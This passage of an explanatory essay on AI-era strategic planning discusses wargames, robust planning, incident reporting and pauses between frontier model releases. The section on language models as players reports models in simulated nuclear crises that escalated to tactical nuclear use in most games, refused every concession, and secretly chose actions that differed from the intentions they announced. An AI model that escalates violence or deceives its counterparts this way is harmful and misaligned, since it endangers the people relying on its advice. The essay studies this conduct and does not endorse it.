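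Rival military systems raise a similar problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that no country will reveal what its military AI can do, so opposing systems will probably meet for the first time in a live crisis. Each army may have tested its own system thoroughly but have no evidence of how the two will react to each other. Breaking the problem into parts is still worthwhile, because planners can use it to find the combinations they know least about and should test or rehearse.

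### Wargames about advanced AI

Wargames let planners watch how the parts of a scenario interact. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI, teams of players represent AI developers and governments, such as those of the United States and China. The teams decide what to develop and how to deal with each other, and facilitators work out what happens next. The people who ran 43 of these games over four years reported that races tended to make the game world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

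RAND's exercises are shorter and focus on one government. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, explain that each scenario is both an acute crisis for the United States and a signpost on the way to transformative AI. One player acts as the national security adviser and leads the others through what the crisis means. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran another scenario four times, with players acting as the senior officials who advise the president. RAND's Girven counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, or an average of 13 or 14 players per run. RAND has since run hundreds of these exercises.

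Such games mostly produce lists of things a government would wish it had. After a scenario involving biological threats, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, proposed better monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, earlier warning of outbreaks, more counterintelligence, and playbooks for using these capabilities. This is a sensible use of a game, because officials who discover they can't trace an outbreak have learned something even if the scenario was unlikely.

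A game can't show how likely its scenario is. Every RAND exercise contains a crisis because the designers wrote one. Suppose 30 of 40 groups of players go to war. That 75% is how often similar players choose war under these rules and after this opening. A thousand more games would make the figure more precise, but it would still apply only to the game. Green's role-players forecast real disputes fairly well, but they acted out disputes that already existed, between parties whose aims were known.

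A war game can reveal how a plan might fail, but planners can easily disregard the result. When the Japanese navy rehearsed the battle of Midway in May 1942, an umpire's dice gave American bombers nine hits, enough to sink two Japanese carriers. Admiral Ugaki Matome, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, which saved one carrier, and later let the other return to play. The next month, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers at Midway. Ugaki may well have been right that nine hits were improbable, but the navy could have prepared for such an attack without knowing the odds.

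Designers can also build their beliefs into a game without noticing. In a US Army War College game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, instructors use a language model to compare the two sides' plans and recommend an outcome. Three of the college's staff write in War Room that they loaded the model with course material but gave it no criteria for success in the first trial. The model weighed risk against decisiveness and considered how well each plan combined different kinds of forces and how it used allies. These criteria largely match what the college teaches. Students who followed the course would therefore tend to do well in the game, whether or not their plans would work in a real war. The game is fine for practice, but their victories aren't evidence that the doctrine works.

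### Language models as players

Researchers can now run wargames without human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

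At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight available concessions in about 650 decisions. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games.

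The rules explain part of this. After each turn, the side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession would nearly always have meant losing territory, which helps explain why the models avoided them. But the rules didn't force the models to escalate, since GPT-5.2 held back under the same rules when it had no deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

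Payne's program also included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the published totals include these 46 accidents. The objection is strong for all-out nuclear war, which happened three times, because a model deliberately chose it only once. It matters much less for tactical weapons, because accidents affected only about 7% of the decisions.

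*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports quite different results in a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the objective, rather than the models' disposition, causes escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Three peaceful games would be consistent with a true rate of nuclear use as high as 63%. Designers could easily run hundreds of games to fix that problem, but they would still have to decide what objectives the players should have.

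Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the models' training data is a likely cause. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials mostly express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. If this is right, the training data has a selection bias much like that of a list of wars, which leaves out the ones leaders avoided.

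Panda and Reddie mainly object that these games produce data about language models, not about people, who still make the decisions in real crises. They would rather use models to help write scenarios and analyse what human players did. Their criticism matters less to planners concerned with transformative AI, who also need to know how AI systems behave in a crisis. The problem for these planners is that the three models were already out of date by late 2026.

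AI Frontiers doubts that the results matter, since no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Payne partly agrees, and told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". But Payne added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes how this went wrong in a game at the Army War College in July 2025. One team adopted an AI system's plan and found half an hour later that the team didn't have the resources to carry it out. A player defended the plan anyway because "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that one game is only an anecdote, but it shows how an adviser with no authority can still influence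 a decision.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use language-model wargames to guide policy without a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument that the system is safe for that purpose, with enough detail for others to check it. The danger is greatest when models both play and umpire. If a model playing a general describes an implausible success and the model umpire accepts it, everyone must treat it as fact on the next turn. Matlin would use such games today only to find weaknesses in the models, which is also what the King's College games do best.

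### Plans that survive many futures

Robust planning doesn't require a reliable forecast. Planners list several possible futures, estimate how each plan would turn out in each one, and choose a plan that does tolerably well in all of them. In the invented example below, a government can rely on ordinary legislation alone, which suits gradual change, or it can also fund inspectors and establish emergency powers now. Higher scores are better.

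| Plan | Gradual change | Rapid change | Rapid change and a serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess: ordinary legislation | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Robust: add inspectors and emergency powers | 80 | 70 | 60 |

If the government thinks the chances of the three futures are 70%, 20% and 10%, the best-guess plan has the higher average score, 79 against 76. But if the true chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, the robust plan scores higher, 73 against 64. The robust plan would also never fall more than 20 points short of the better choice, while the best-guess plan could fall 50 points short. Giving up three points on average is a small sacrifice for protection against a forecast that may be wrong.

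Britain's Environment Agency used this kind of reasoning in its 2012 plan to protect London from tidal floods. Scientists couldn't say how fast the sea would rise, so the planners considered a range of increases, up to 2.7 metres by 2100. They chose modest improvements to the existing defences that made sense in any case, listed the larger works that might follow, and set dates for choosing among them. They also monitored the sea level and other conditions. In 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences in west London from 2065 to 2050. RAND's bomber-base study, by contrast, looked for the system that would best survive one particular kind of attack.

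Governments have begun to plan for AI in a similar way. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, grew out of a full-day exercise held with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025. It recommends that governments start preparing now for the most challenging scenarios, because these are becoming more plausible and may arrive soon. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national strategy.

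The essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* accepts that rivals will keep competing for now, but urges them to prepare, as a precaution, detailed plans for switching to cooperation later, based on defensive weapons and checks that each side can trust. It argues for these plans on the grounds that no competitor can predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop or who would win a war between adaptive AI systems. Writing the plans takes few resources and commits nobody. It is much less certain that they would work, since the essay assumes that AI will make large-scale defence and verification practical before a crisis forces a decision.

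The main weakness of robust planning is that the answer depends on which futures the planners list. Suppose someone adds a future in which a spy among the inspectors passes the leading country's secrets to a rival. A plan that had looked robust might score zero in that future. Some choices may have no robust option. A government that mainly fears a reckless race might want a single, closely supervised AI project, while one that mainly fears a coup would want several independent projects that can check each other. Planners can't do both, so they still have to judge which danger is more likely.

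### Learning before the next step

Planners can guess less by arranging to learn sooner. A developer can release a system to a few users first, people can report mistakes and near misses, and everyone can agree to wait between steps while someone examines the results.

Aviation shows why companies need to share these reports with each other. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The accident led the American government to set up a confidential system in 1976 through which crews from every airline report such mistakes. A company that sees an AI system do something dangerous could warn its competitors in the same way,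 although it might fear that the warning would hurt its reputation.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed planned observations for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. One evaluator, METR, has already worked inside Anthropic. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

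The waits would not slow AI down much by themselves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. A wait is therefore useful mainly for what people learn during it, which depends on how much they test. If a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, testers who watch it do 10,000 tasks have only about a 10% chance of seeing this, while those who watch 300,000 have a 95% chance. A 14-day wait with heavy testing could easily reveal more than a 90-day wait with little testing.

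A harder objection is that early systems may not resemble later ones. Payne's results show that observers can misjudge even a single model, since anyone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it cautious. A later model may also have abilities that no earlier one had, so tests of earlier models would give no warning of them.

Nuclear physics provides one example of theory correctly predicting the result of a new experiment and one of it failing to. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, they pulled the last control rod out a little at a time and counted neutrons after each step. They had a theory of how the count should rise, so they could predict from the early steps when the chain reaction would sustain itself. In March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, expecting an explosion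 equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million, and the fallout harmed islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had tested a hydrogen bomb before, but this one used a new solid fuel containing a form of lithium that they wrongly thought would add almost nothing to the explosion.

AI developers are somewhere between these two cases. They can predict fairly well how some test scores will improve with more computing power, but they have no theory like Fermi's for predicting when a system will become dangerous. Smaller steps help because each model then resembles the last more closely. But a change in how a model is built or used, such as a new training method or control over equipment that people used to run, can make earlier observations a poor guide even if the step looks small. Planners who can't wait long after every model should save the longest waits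 for changes of that kind.
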